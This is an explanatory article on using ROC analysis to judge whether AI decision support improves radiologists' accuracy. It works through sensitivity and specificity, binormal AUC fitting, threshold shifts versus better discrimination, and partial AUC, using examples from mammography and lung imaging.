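# Does AI decision support improve radiologists' diagnostic accuracy? ROC analysis of readings with and without assistance

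## What does it mean for AI support to improve a radiologist's accuracy?

AI decision support in radiology is software that analyses a medical image, such as a mammogram or a chest X-ray, and shows its result to the radiologist, who still makes the diagnosis. To test whether the software helps, researchers usually ask a group of radiologists to interpret a set of images with and without it, then compare the two sets of answers using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. This method measures how well a person or a test distinguishes patients who have a disease from those who do not, across the full range of thresholds for calling an image abnormal, from strict to lenient.

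The simplest output is a mark, such as a circle around a suspicious spot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews these products before sale, describes computer-assisted detection devices in its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) as systems that "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image. Other products lay a heat map over the image, with stronger colours on the areas the software rates as more suspicious, or give a score or a probability of disease for the whole examination. Some products show their output only after the radiologist has formed a first opinion, and others show it from the start. According to the FDA, performance may depend on this timing, as well as on the number, size and shape of the marks and the user's knowledge of what the software is designed to mark. A finding that AI support improves accuracy with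 one kind of display, at one point in the reading, may therefore not hold for a different display or timing.

### The software, the reader and the patient

People who call an AI system accurate may mean that the software classifies images well on its own, that radiologists interpret images better with its output than without it, or that patients end up healthier because a hospital uses it. These are separate questions, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

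A program that detects fewer cancers by itself can help a radiologist more if it finds the ones the radiologist misses. Suppose a radiologist examines the images of 200 patients with cancer and finds 140 of the cancers. Program X detects the same 140 and 20 more. Program Y detects only 100, but 50 of those are among the 60 that the radiologist missed. Leaving false alarms aside, a radiologist who accepted every correct prompt would find 160 cancers with X and 190 with Y. These figures are upper limits, because radiologists sometimes dismiss a correct prompt and sometimes follow a wrong one. The FDA accordingly covers the performance of the software alone in a separate guidance. For the devices it classes as medical image analyzers, it also requires test results showing that readers perform better with the device, and it generally considers the same kind of reading without the device to be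 the most relevant comparison.

Effects on patients are harder to establish than effects on accuracy. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, lists six levels for judging a diagnostic test: technical quality, diagnostic accuracy, and effects on the physician's thinking, on treatment, on the patient's health, and on society. ROC analysis measures the second. Metz writes that most imaging studies stop there because it is the lowest level that includes a human observer and often the highest at which rigorous methods are practical. A definitive answer about patients' health requires randomized trials, which are expensive and ethically difficult.

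The hierarchy alone does not separate the software's accuracy from the reader's, since both fall under the same level. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) used it to sort the published evidence on 173 commercial products, and its lowest category combines technical quality with diagnostic accuracy. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reports the two kinds of accuracy separately. Software working alone detected 82 to 92% of fractures on radiographs. In a separate group of radiograph studies, readers detected 3.6 to 13 percentage points more of the diseased cases with AI than without it. For mammography, the review cites a randomized screening trial that detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the comparison group. The trial comes closest to measuring what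 matters to patients, but a detection rate counts diagnoses and does not show whether the additional women diagnosed live longer.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Measuring a reader's accuracy requires cases, readers and a reference standard. A case is one patient's examination, with or without the disease in question. A reader is the clinician, usually a radiologist, who interprets it. The reference standard is the evidence that investigators take as the truth about the case. Krupinski (2017) explains in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* that in radiology this is often pathology, the laboratory examination of tissue, and that panels of experts often decide where no definitive test exists.

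Most people who are screened never have a biopsy, so investigators rely on follow-up to determine who had cancer. In *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*, the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a US network of mammography registries, counts an examination as a cancer if a tissue diagnosis of cancer follows within one year, and as a non-cancer otherwise. A Korean comparison of radiologists with AI, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, also used a twelve-month window, and its investigators identified diagnoses by linking the screening records to the national cancer registry.

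Once the truth is settled, every yes-or-no reading falls into one of four groups. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, illustrates them with invented figures for a diagnostic test, "Test A", on 1,200 cases:

| | Called positive | Called negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disease present** | 140 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 200 |
| **Disease absent** | 100 (false positives) | 900 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
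| **Total** | 240 | 960 | 1,200 |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive fraction (TPF), is the share of diseased cases called positive, here 140 of 200, or 0.70. Specificity is the share of non-diseased cases called negative, here 900 of 1,000, or 0.90. One minus specificity is the false positive fraction (FPF), here 0.10. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one row of the table, so seeing more or fewer diseased patients does not by itself change either, as long as the reader keeps judging cases the same way.

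### Why percentage correct misleads

The most natural measure of accuracy is the percentage of cases that the reader gets right. In the table it is 1,040 of 1,200, or about 87%. It has two faults, and the first is its dependence on how common the disease is:

percentage correct = sensitivity × (share of cases with disease) + specificity × (share of cases without disease)

Metz calculates that, with sensitivity fixed at 0.70 and specificity at 0.90, the percentage correct would fall from 87% to 78% if the share of diseased cases rose from 17% to 60%, even though readers' skill had not changed.

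The measure is nearly useless when a disease is rare. *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (2016) covers 1.68 million US screening examinations from 2007 to 2013. Radiologists detected 5.1 cancers and missed 0.8 per 1,000 examinations, or about 6 in total. The proportion is much the same in a more recent multi-site study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, whose 22,673 participants included 130 women with a cancer found at screening or within the following year. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a reader who called every mammogram normal without looking at it would find no cancers but would still be right 99.4% of the time.

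The radiologists in the US benchmarks had an average sensitivity of 86.9% and an average specificity of 88.9%. Among 1,000 women of whom 6 have cancer, those rates mean about 5 cancers found, 1 missed, and about 110 healthy women called back for further tests. The radiologists are correct for about 88.9% of the women, more than ten percentage points below a reader who calls every woman healthy without looking at the images. An AI product that discouraged radiologists from ever calling anything positive could therefore look excellent if it were judged by percentage correct.

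The other fault of percentage correct is that it counts missed disease and false alarms as equal errors, which is a problem even when the share of diseased cases is fixed. Metz gives a second invented test, "Test B", for the same 1,200 cases. It produces 80 true positives, 120 false negatives, 40 false positives and 960 true negatives, so its sensitivity is only 0.40 but its specificity is 0.96. Test B misses twice as many diseased patients as Test A and raises fewer than half as many false alarms, yet both tests give 1,040 correct answers. A missed cancer and an unnecessary recall have very different consequences for the patient, so a physician most needs to know how often each occurs, and the percentage correct does not show this.

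### Why one pair of figures is still not enough

Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately removes both faults, but the two measures still depend on the reader's threshold, the level of suspicion at which a case counts as positive. This is the most important problem for judging AI support. The threshold is partly a matter of choice, because many images are neither plainly normal nor plainly diseased.

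In mammography, for example, radiologists commonly report results in the BI-RADS categories of the American College of Radiology, where 1 and 2 mean normal or benign findings, 3 means a probably benign finding, 4 and 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer, and 0 means the examination needs more imaging. The Korean study *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* counts category 3 as positive. The American BCSC counts it as negative unless the radiologist recommended immediate follow-up. If both rules were applied to the same reports, the Korean rule would give equal or higher sensitivity and equal or lower specificity. Any difference would come from the rule, because the radiologists' eyesight and judgement would be the same.

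Readers also differ in their thresholds. Metz gives the example of two equally skilled radiologists, one of whom recommends biopsy at the slightest hint of abnormality. That radiologist will detect more cancers than the other but will also send more healthy women for biopsy. Each threshold gives a reader one pair of FPF and TPF values, called an operating point in ROC analysis. The two radiologists have different operating points but are equally able to distinguish women with cancer from those without it.

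In the BCSC figures, radiologists' sensitivity runs from 80.7% at the 10th percentile to 93.8% at the 90th, and their specificity from 82.6% to 94.1%. These ranges don't show how much of the variation comes from skill and how much from threshold. BCSC's *Performance Measures* has newer data, from 2011 to 2021, on digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers. In those data, 94.3% of radiologists reached the recommended range for sensitivity but only 72.1% reached it for specificity. Lenient thresholds would produce that pattern, but it could also mean that the experts who set the ranges made one target harder to reach than the other.

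Suppose Test B's figures belong to a radiologist working without AI, and Test A's to the same radiologist working with it. With AI, sensitivity rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and specificity falls from 0.96 to 0.90. These figures alone do not show whether the software made the radiologist more accurate. That depends on the sensitivity the radiologist could have reached unassisted at the same false positive fraction of 0.10. If that sensitivity is 0.55, the software has improved accuracy. If it is 0.70, the software has only made the radiologist more willing to call cases positive, and an instruction to be less cautious might have had the same effect. If it is 0.80, the radiologist discriminates better without the software, even though the recorded sensitivity is higher with it.

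Weighing errors by their consequences can rank two tests, but only at the thresholds at which they were used. Metz rightly notes that Test A is worse where false positives have overriding consequences, and Test B where misses do. However, either test could have different error rates at another threshold, which could change the ranking.

The ROC curve addresses the problem by covering all thresholds. It plots the true-positive fraction against the false-positive fraction as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and investigators estimate it from graded ratings of suspicion. If the curve for assisted reading is higher everywhere than the curve for unassisted reading, the assisted reader detects more disease at any given false-positive fraction. In ROC studies, this is the clearest sense in which AI support can improve a radiologist's accuracy.

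### From radar to radiology

Krupinski traces ROC analysis to the early 1950s and to signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present against a noisy background. It was first applied to radar operators watching for aircraft and missiles. An operator told to miss nothing will report more aircraft and more false alarms without seeing the screen any better, so engineers needed to separate how well operators detected aircraft from how willing they were to report them. Psychologists later used the same analysis in experiments on human perception.

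Soon after the Second World War, investigators tried to determine which of four X-ray techniques was best for tuberculosis screening. Krupinski recounts that radiologists disagreed so much with one another, and with their own earlier readings, that nobody could tell. The investigators had assumed that radiologists would see the same things in the same image. The disagreement showed that radiology needed a method such as ROC analysis, which Lee Lusted, a radiologist, brought into medicine in the 1960s. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976) make an argument for it in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* that applies equally to AI. When an observer makes more true positive and more false positive decisions with one imaging system than with another, the cause may be better detection or a different threshold, which the observer may have adopted unknowingly.

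Charles Metz, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then did much to make the method usable by others. Shiraishi and Doi (2018), in *Charles Edgar Metz, Ph.D. (1942–2012)*, credit him with a 1978 introductory paper cited more than 5,000 times and with software distributed to more than 15,000 registered users. Lusted had asked his observers to rate their confidence on a five-category scale, and most ROC studies did the same, although observers found it hard to sort subtle findings into so few categories. In the early 1990s, Metz proposed a way to fit the curve to ratings on a continuous scale.

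## How do ratings become an ROC curve?

Investigators build an ROC curve by counting a reader's suspicion ratings at every possible threshold. The arithmetic is the same for readings with and without AI assistance.

In *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm* of an online book on ROC analysis, Chakraborty works through the arithmetic with ratings from a 1989 study by Barnes and colleagues, which compared two X-ray techniques for detecting subtle interstitial lung disease. The reader rated 60 non-diseased and 50 diseased cases on a five-point scale: 1 for definitely non-diseased, 2 for probably non-diseased, 3 for could be either, 4 for probably diseased and 5 for definitely diseased.

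| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-diseased cases** | 30 | 19 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| **Diseased cases** | 5 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 22 | 50 |

The non-diseased cases cluster at the low end of the scale and the diseased cases at the high end, but the two groups overlap. This reader rated five patients with the disease as definitely healthy and one healthy patient as definitely diseased.

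### Counting at each threshold

At the strictest threshold, only a rating of 5 counts as positive. One of the 60 non-diseased cases has a 5, so the FPF is 1/60, or 0.017. Of the 50 diseased cases, 22 have a 5, so the TPF is 0.44. These two numbers are the first operating point. Lowering the threshold to "4 or more" adds the cases with a 4, for a total of 3 non-diseased and 34 diseased cases. Each further step adds one category.

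| Positive if the rating is | Non-diseased cases called positive | Diseased cases called positive | FPF | TPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 22 | 0.017 | 0.44 |
| 4 or more | 3 | 34 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 3 or more | 11 | 39 | 0.183 | 0.78 |
| 2 or more | 30 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Calling every case positive gives the point (1, 1), and calling none positive gives (0, 0). Every ROC curve contains both points, whatever the reader's skill. Connecting all six points in order with straight lines gives the empirical ROC curve.

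Lowering the threshold can only add positive calls, so the point never moves down or to the left. A category that contains only diseased cases moves the point straight up, and one that contains only non-diseased cases moves it straight to the right. If the reader never uses a category, the point does not move and the curve has one fewer point.

Five ratings give four useful points because there are four boundaries between them. A scale with R ratings is equivalent to R−1 yes-or-no tests taken at once. A reader who gives a rating of 4 answers "yes" to "at least 2?", "at least 3?" and "at least 4?", and "no" to "at least 5?". Psychologists have used the same reasoning to study memory. In *An efficient non-parametric analysis of recognition memory*, a person rates 100 old and 100 new items for familiarity, and adding up the ratings category by category gives n−1 pairs of scores from an n-point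 scale.

The alternative is for the radiologist to read all 110 cases four times, with instructions to be more lenient each time. Chakraborty considers this impractical because the radiologist would start to remember the cases. Ratings avoid the repetition, but the reader must keep four thresholds steady throughout the study. If a reader starts to accept weaker evidence for "probably diseased" halfway through, the cases rated 4 reflect two different thresholds, and the resulting operating point matches neither of them.

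### The area as a comparison of pairs

The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, the AUC. It can be calculated without drawing the curve, by pairing each of the 50 diseased cases with each of the 60 non-diseased ones, which makes 3,000 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the diseased case is rated higher, one half if the ratings are equal, and 0 if the non-diseased case is rated higher.

| Rating of the diseased case | Diseased cases | Non-diseased cases with a lower rating | Non-diseased cases with the same rating | Score |
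|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 59 | 1 | 22 × 59.5 = 1,309 |
| 4 | 12 | 57 | 2 | 12 × 58 = 696 |
| 3 | 5 | 49 | 8 | 5 × 53 = 265 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 | 19 | 6 × 39.5 = 237 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 5 × 15 = 75 |

The scores add up to 2,582, so their average is 2,582/3,000, or 0.861. This average is called the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney statistic, and statisticians normally use it to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another.

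The area under the empirical curve is also exactly 0.861. Horizontal lines at the heights of the operating points divide it into five slices, and the area of each slice equals the contribution of one row in the table above. The slice between TPF 0.68 and TPF 0.78 is 5/50 high, because five diseased cases have a rating of 3. It runs from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot. Its upper edge is 49/60 long, the share of non-diseased cases rated below 3, and its lower edge is 57/60 long, the share rated 3 or below. The average length is 53/60, so the area of the slice is (5 × 53)/3,000, the same as the contribution of the diseased cases rated 3. The other slices match their rows in the same way, and the half point for ties corresponds to the slope of the line between two operating points.

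Bamber (1975) proved this equality in general in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, and *Chapter 12 Empirical AUC*, also from Chakraborty's book, adapts the proof. Radiologists mostly know it from Hanley and McNeil's *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982). Hanley and McNeil connected the area and the Wilcoxon statistic through a more intuitive quantity, the probability that a random diseased case looks more suspicious than a random non-diseased one.

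Their argument first links the area to this probability, using a result Green and Swets published in 1966. With an unlimited supply of cases and an infinitely fine scale, the threshold can be set exactly at the level of suspicion of a randomly chosen non-diseased case. The TPF at that threshold is the chance that a random diseased case ranks above it. Repeating this for all the non-diseased cases moves the threshold in equal steps along the FPF axis, so the average of these chances is the average height of the curve, which is its area. This reasoning holds however suspicion is distributed among the cases. The link to the Wilcoxon statistic follows directly, because the statistic is the average result of all such comparisons in the sample.

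Green and Swets considered an experiment in which the observer sees two images side by side and picks the one with the signal. A rating study estimates the result of that experiment from images read separately, and it needs fewer images. Hanley and McNeil illustrate the method with one reader's ratings of 109 head CT images. They calculate that a side-by-side experiment would have needed about 100 pairs, or 200 images, for similar precision.

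Each case in the lung data appears in dozens of the 3,000 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as independent would give the AUC a standard error of only 0.006. Hanley and McNeil's approximate formula, which allows for the overlap, gives about 0.037. With 110 cases, the uncertainty is large enough to hide a modest improvement.

An AUC of 0.861 describes how well the reader ranked pairs of patients, not that the reader diagnosed 86.1% of the patients correctly. Radiologists in practice see one patient at a time, so some may find pairs artificial. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a practical review, also interprets the AUC as the average sensitivity over all possible values of specificity.

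### A model of suspicion

The empirical curve is made of straight lines because the rating scale has only a few categories. A reader with a threshold between "3 or more" and "4 or more" would produce a point between the two observed ones, probably a little above the line joining them, because ROC curves usually bend outwards. To estimate the smooth curve, investigators need an assumption about how the ratings arise.

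The binormal model, which Chakraborty explains in *Chapter 6 Binormal model*, is the most common. It assumes that each case produces a level of suspicion in the reader, an unobserved number on a continuous scale. Among non-diseased cases, these numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, values that only set the zero and unit of the scale. Among diseased cases, they follow another normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reader divides the scale into intervals with four cut points and rates each case by the interval its number falls in.

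Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. If a threshold sits at cut point c, the FPF is the share of non-diseased cases above c, and the TPF is the share of diseased cases above c:

FPF = Φ(−c)

TPF = Φ((μ − c)/σ)

The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, turns a share back into a position on the scale, so c = −Φ⁻¹(FPF). Substituting this into the formula for TPF removes the cut point and leaves the equation of the whole curve. By convention it uses a = μ/σ and b = 1/σ:

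TPF = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(FPF))

Two numbers, a and b, therefore determine the curve. A larger a means that the diseased cases are further from the non-diseased ones, and b is the spread of the non-diseased cases divided by the spread of the diseased ones.

The area follows from its meaning as a comparison of pairs. Take the suspicion of a random diseased case and subtract that of a random non-diseased case. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal, here with mean μ and variance 1 + σ². The diseased case ranks higher whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). In terms of a and b:

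AUC = Φ(a/√(1 + b²))

For the lung data, the best-fitting values are a = 1.320 and b = 0.607, which correspond to a mean of 2.17 and a standard deviation of 1.65 for the diseased cases. The AUC is 0.870, with a standard error of 0.038. The equation also gives the sensitivity at thresholds the reader never used. At an FPF of 0.10, Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28, so the TPF is Φ(1.320 − 0.607 × 1.28), or about 0.71. Investigators need this kind of estimate when assisted and unassisted reading produce different false positive fractions.

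Diseased cases usually vary more than non-diseased ones, as they do here. *Chapter 13 Binormal model*, another edition of Chakraborty's chapter, suggests that this is because they are a mixture. Some lesions are obvious and others faint, and sometimes the reader misses the lesion but suspects a harmless spot elsewhere in the image. A mixture of high and low values spreads more widely than either group alone.

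A simpler model gives both groups the same standard deviation. It has only one unknown, so it can be fitted to a single operating point, which makes it attractive for studies that record only yes or no. Chakraborty fits it to the most lenient point in the lung data, (0.5, 0.9), and obtains an AUC of 0.818, but the curve misses the other three points. Fitting the model to each of those points instead, from lenient to strict, gives AUCs of about 0.88, 0.93 and 0.92. All four AUCs come from the same reader's ratings and differ only because the threshold does. Someone who used this model to compare two yes-or-no readings could mistake a change in threshold for a change in skill.

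The smooth curve tends to have a slightly larger area than the empirical one:

| Data | Empirical AUC | Binormal AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty's example: lung disease, 110 cases | 0.861 | 0.870 |
| Hanley and McNeil: head CT, 109 cases | 0.893 | 0.911 |
| *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*: lung nodules, 70 cases | 0.728 | 0.734 |

The gap arises because the straight lines cut below the smooth curve, and Hanley and McNeil expect it whenever readers have only five or six categories. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* therefore recommends the binormal estimate for such scales, unless the ratings are so bunched at the extremes that the fit fails. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two estimates nearly coincide. In these examples the gap is smaller than the standard error but comparable to some of the improvements researchers look for, so readings with and without assistance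 need the same estimation method.

### Finding the best fit

Before computers were common, investigators fitted the curve by eye. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides of the curve's equation gives

Φ⁻¹(TPF) = a + bΦ⁻¹(FPF)

which is a straight line with intercept a and slope b. They plotted the operating points on special graph paper that made this conversion, and drew the line that seemed closest.

A computer can draw the line by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to points. For the lung data this gives a = 1.329, b = 0.631 and an AUC of 0.869, which is close to the better estimate. The method is still wrong in principle because it treats the points as independent, although each operating point includes all the cases counted in the stricter ones. It also assumes that only the vertical coordinate contains error, but FPF and TPF are both estimated from limited samples of cases.

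Dorfman and Alf solved the problem in 1969 with maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed counts most probable. Chakraborty credits them with the first valid way to estimate the AUC from rating counts. *Maximum-likelihood estimation of receiver operating characteristic curve parameters* had already applied the same principle, but with logistic distributions because they are mathematically more convenient than normal ones.

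The procedure starts with guesses for a, b and the four cut points, and uses them to calculate the probability of each rating. A non-diseased case gets a 3 if its suspicion falls between the second and third cut points, so the probability of a 3 is the area under the non-diseased distribution between those points. At the final values this area is 0.120, so the model predicts 7.2 ratings of 3 among the 60 non-diseased cases, and the reader gave 8. For diseased cases the probability is 0.126, so the model predicts 6.3 ratings of 3 among 50 cases, and the reader gave 5.

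The likelihood of the whole table combines ten such probabilities, one for each cell. Eight non-diseased cases received a 3, so that cell's probability enters the product eight times. Multiplying 110 numbers below 1 gives a result too small for convenient computing, so programs add logarithms instead:

log-likelihood = sum over all cells of (number of cases in the cell) × log(probability of the cell)

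A constant that does not depend on the six numbers drops out. The program then adjusts the guess, recalculates the sum, and continues until no adjustment increases it. For the lung data it arrives at these cut points:

| Boundary between ratings | Cut point | Fitted (FPF, TPF) | Observed (FPF, TPF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 2.397 | (0.008, 0.446) | (0.017, 0.44) |
| 3 and 4 | 1.516 | (0.065, 0.655) | (0.05, 0.68) |
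| 2 and 3 | 0.896 | (0.185, 0.781) | (0.183, 0.78) |
| 1 and 2 | 0.008 | (0.497, 0.906) | (0.5, 0.90) |

The fitted points lie close to the observed ones, but this is only modest support for the model because the program fitted six parameters to just eight free counts. Each of the two rows in the counts table has four free counts, since the fifth follows from the row total. A chi-square test can check the fit by comparing predicted with observed counts. Chakraborty's version requires at least five cases in each cell, and this table doesn't meet that requirement because only two non-diseased cases were rated 4 and one was rated 5.

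### Why the numbers on the scale are only labels

The cut points are not evenly spaced. On the scale of suspicion, a rating of 2 covers a band 0.89 wide, a rating of 3 covers 0.62 and a rating of 4 covers 0.88, while ratings of 1 and 5 have no outer limit. Going from 2 to 3 is therefore not the same change in suspicion as going from 3 to 4.

The numbers 1 to 5 only show the order of the categories. Replacing them with the letters A to E, or with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, would not change any count in the table, so the operating points, pair comparisons, fitted curve and estimated cut points would also stay the same.

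Relabelling the rating categories can reverse a comparison of average ratings, even when the categories stay in the same order. If a reader rates two diseased cases 3 and 3 without AI, and 2 and 5 with it, the average rises from 3 to 3.5, and the AI seems to have made the reader more suspicious of disease. If the investigators had labelled the same five categories 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, the same judgements would be 8 and 8 without AI and 2 and 10 with it, and the average would fall from 8 to 6. The direction of the change depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, so it can't be a finding about the reader.

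Chakraborty knows of a publication that nevertheless reported that an imaging technique increased the average confidence rating for diseased cases. Even if the rating scale justified averaging, the increase would be little evidence of better accuracy, because the technique might have raised the average for non-diseased cases by just as much.

Ratings on a fine scale are easier to mistake for measurements. When a reader moves a slider between 0 and 100, the computer may record 63.45, but nothing guarantees that the step from 0 to 10 represents a tenth of the change in confidence between 0 and 100. The valid methods still use only the order of the values.

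Because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the cases, the binormal model can apply even when ratings pile up at one end of the scale and their histogram looks nothing like two bell curves, a pattern critics often cite against the model. The model's normal distributions describe the hidden scale of suspicion, which investigators can stretch or compress freely as long as the cases stay in the same order. The model requires only that some such adjustment would make both distributions roughly normal at once.

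Hanley (1996), in *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*, tested this on pairs of distributions with clearly non-normal shapes. He rescaled each pair so that the non-diseased distribution became exactly normal, and found that the diseased one then looked close to normal too. He judged the closeness by eye, reasoning that studies rarely have enough cases to detect small departures from normality. He also cites two earlier investigations of rating data, and neither found a case where the model would be seriously misleading. A non-normal histogram is therefore a poor reason to reject the model, although the model does fail on some sets of ratings for other reasons.

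Readers also differ in how they use the labels. A colleague as skilled as the reader in the lung study might give a 4 ("probably diseased") to every case that the original reader rates 3 or 4. The colleague's threshold of "4 or more" would then give the point (0.183, 0.78), the same point that "3 or more" gives for the original reader. Chakraborty criticises a publication that used one numerical rating as the threshold for every observer, since this assumes that a 4 means the same to all of them. For the same reason, investigators who combine several readers cannot simply average their ratings of a case.

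### Which rating means "diseased"?

An ROC curve covers every threshold, but a radiologist has to decide whether a particular patient needs further tests, so many studies also report a single sensitivity and specificity. With the five-point scale, it is not clear which rating should be the threshold for a positive decision. In the lung data, a threshold of "2 or more" gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.50, "3 or more" gives 0.78 and 0.82, and "4 or more" gives 0.68 and 0.95. The middle category is the hardest to classify as positive or negative, because its label does not show whether the reader would have acted on the case.

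Investigators can set the threshold in advance by telling readers that a 4 or a 5 means they would report the patient as diseased. Chakraborty doubts that this works well, because the radiologist "can only pretend so far" that a laboratory reading has clinical consequences. He also thinks an operating point from a laboratory study reveals little about where radiologists set their thresholds in practice.

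For investigators who still want one, he recommends asking two questions about each case. The first is whether the case is diseased, yes or no. The second is how confident the reader is in that answer: low, medium or high. Together the answers form a six-point scale:

| Is the case diseased? | Confidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 6 |
| Yes | Medium | 5 |
| Yes | Low | 4 |
| No | Low | 3 |
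| No | Medium | 2 |
| No | High | 1 |

The order of confidence reverses in the lower half because a reader who is very sure that a case is healthy has the least suspicion of disease. The six ratings give five operating points, enough to draw a curve. The point for "4 or more" represents the reader's yes-or-no decision, since every rating from 4 upwards began with a "yes". Investigators do not have to choose it afterwards, and it means the same thing for every reader even if readers use "low" and "high" differently.

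Macmillan and Creelman's textbook on detection theory describes the same two-question design for an experiment on recognising odours. In radiology, Chakraborty's experience is that ratings on this scale vary by about half a category, so a radiologist who rates a difficult case twice, with enough time in between, is about equally likely to give it a 3 or a 4 each time. A 3 counts as "no" and a 4 as "yes", so some borderline decisions will change between an unassisted and an assisted reading even if the AI has no effect on the reader.

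## Has accuracy improved, or has the reader only moved the threshold?

A rise in sensitivity with AI support may reflect only a more lenient threshold. An invented example separates such a shift from better discrimination.

Suppose a radiologist's suspicion follows the binormal model, with a mean of 0 among healthy patients, a mean of 1.5 among diseased patients, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Working alone, the radiologist calls a case positive when suspicion exceeds 1.0. Sensitivity is then Φ(1.5 − 1.0), or 69%, and specificity is Φ(1.0), or 84%. The separation between the two means is 1.5, which gives an AUC of 0.856.

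Product A makes the radiologist more lenient, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5, but every case looks as suspicious as before. Product B leaves the threshold at 1.0 but makes diseased cases look more suspicious, which increases their separation from non-diseased cases to 2.0.

| | Separation | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unassisted** | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 84% | 0.856 |
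| **With product A** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 69% | 0.856 |
| **With product B** | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 84% | 0.921 |

Both products add 15 percentage points of sensitivity, but only B improves discrimination. Among 1,000 women of whom 6 have cancer, either product would help the radiologist find about one more cancer. False alarms would rise from 158 to 307 with A and stay at 158 with B.

According to the unassisted ROC curve, the radiologist working alone would also reach a sensitivity of 84% at A's false positive fraction of 0.31, so A has only moved the operating point along that curve. At B's false positive fraction of 0.16, the unassisted curve gives a sensitivity of 69%, so B's operating point is 15 percentage points above it.

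Better discrimination can raise specificity while leaving sensitivity unchanged. If the radiologist used B with a stricter threshold of 1.5, sensitivity would stay at 69%, specificity would rise to 93%, and false alarms would fall from 158 to 66. Investigators who recorded only sensitivity would conclude that B had no effect.

### A larger area with no change in decisions

AUC can also rise even if no patient's diagnosis changes. In the lung disease ratings used earlier to build an ROC curve, the reader rated five diseased cases 1, "definitely non-diseased". Suppose software led the reader to rate all five 3, "could be either", and changed nothing else. In the comparison of pairs, each of these cases would score 53 instead of 15. The total would rise from 2,582 to 2,772 out of 3,000, and the AUC from 0.861 to 0.924.

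That is almost as large a gain as product B's. Yet if the reader acts only on ratings of 4 or 5, sensitivity stays at 0.68 and the false positive fraction at 0.05. The reader ranks the cases better, but only among those rated below 4. A colleague who acted on ratings of 3 or more would benefit, because sensitivity would rise from 0.78 to 0.88.

Real readers' AUC and sensitivity do not always rise together. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes a reader of colon CT scans whose AUC rose sharply with computer assistance but whose sensitivity did not. Two other readers gained more than 20 percentage points of sensitivity while their AUC fell.

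### When the curves cross

The curves for the unassisted reader and for product B never cross, because both come from distributions with equal spread. B is better at every threshold, so comparing the areas under the curves ranks them correctly. When two curves do cross, the ranking depends on the threshold.

A third invented product, C, shows how much a comparison of areas can then miss. Suppose C makes the radiologist much more suspicious of the cancers it marks and less suspicious of those it does not, so that suspicion varies more among diseased patients. In the binormal model, let b fall from 1 to 0.5 and a from 1.5 to 1.186, values chosen to keep the AUC at 0.856.

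| False positive fraction | Sensitivity unassisted | Sensitivity with product C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59% | 71% |
| 0.27 (curves cross) | 81% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 93% | 88% |

With C, a radiologist who raises few false alarms would find 12 more of every 100 cancers, while one who calls half of all healthy patients positive would find 5 fewer. These gains and losses cancel out in the area under the full ROC curve, although few radiologists would ever have a false-positive rate high enough for C to make them miss more cancers.

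One remedy is the partial area under the ROC curve, which covers only a chosen range of false positive fractions. For specificities between 80% and 100%, the false positive fraction runs from 0 to 0.2, so the largest possible partial area is 0.2. Dividing the partial area by 0.2 gives the average sensitivity over that range.

van Zelst, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of radiologists' findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software*, compared both areas for automated 3D breast ultrasound, a scan that can reveal cancers hidden by dense tissue on a mammogram but also leads to many unnecessary recalls. Eight readers examined 120 scans, each of one breast. Thirty scans showed cancer, 30 showed benign lesions and 60 were normal. The readers marked suspicious places and rated them from 0 to 100. The investigators then kept a reader's finding only if the software had marked a place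 within 10 millimetres of it, and counted every other finding as negative.

| Pooled result | Readers alone | After the software check | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full area | 0.823 | 0.833 | 0.743 |
| Partial area, 80 to 100% specificity | 0.126 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 65.4% | 72.7% | 0.061 |

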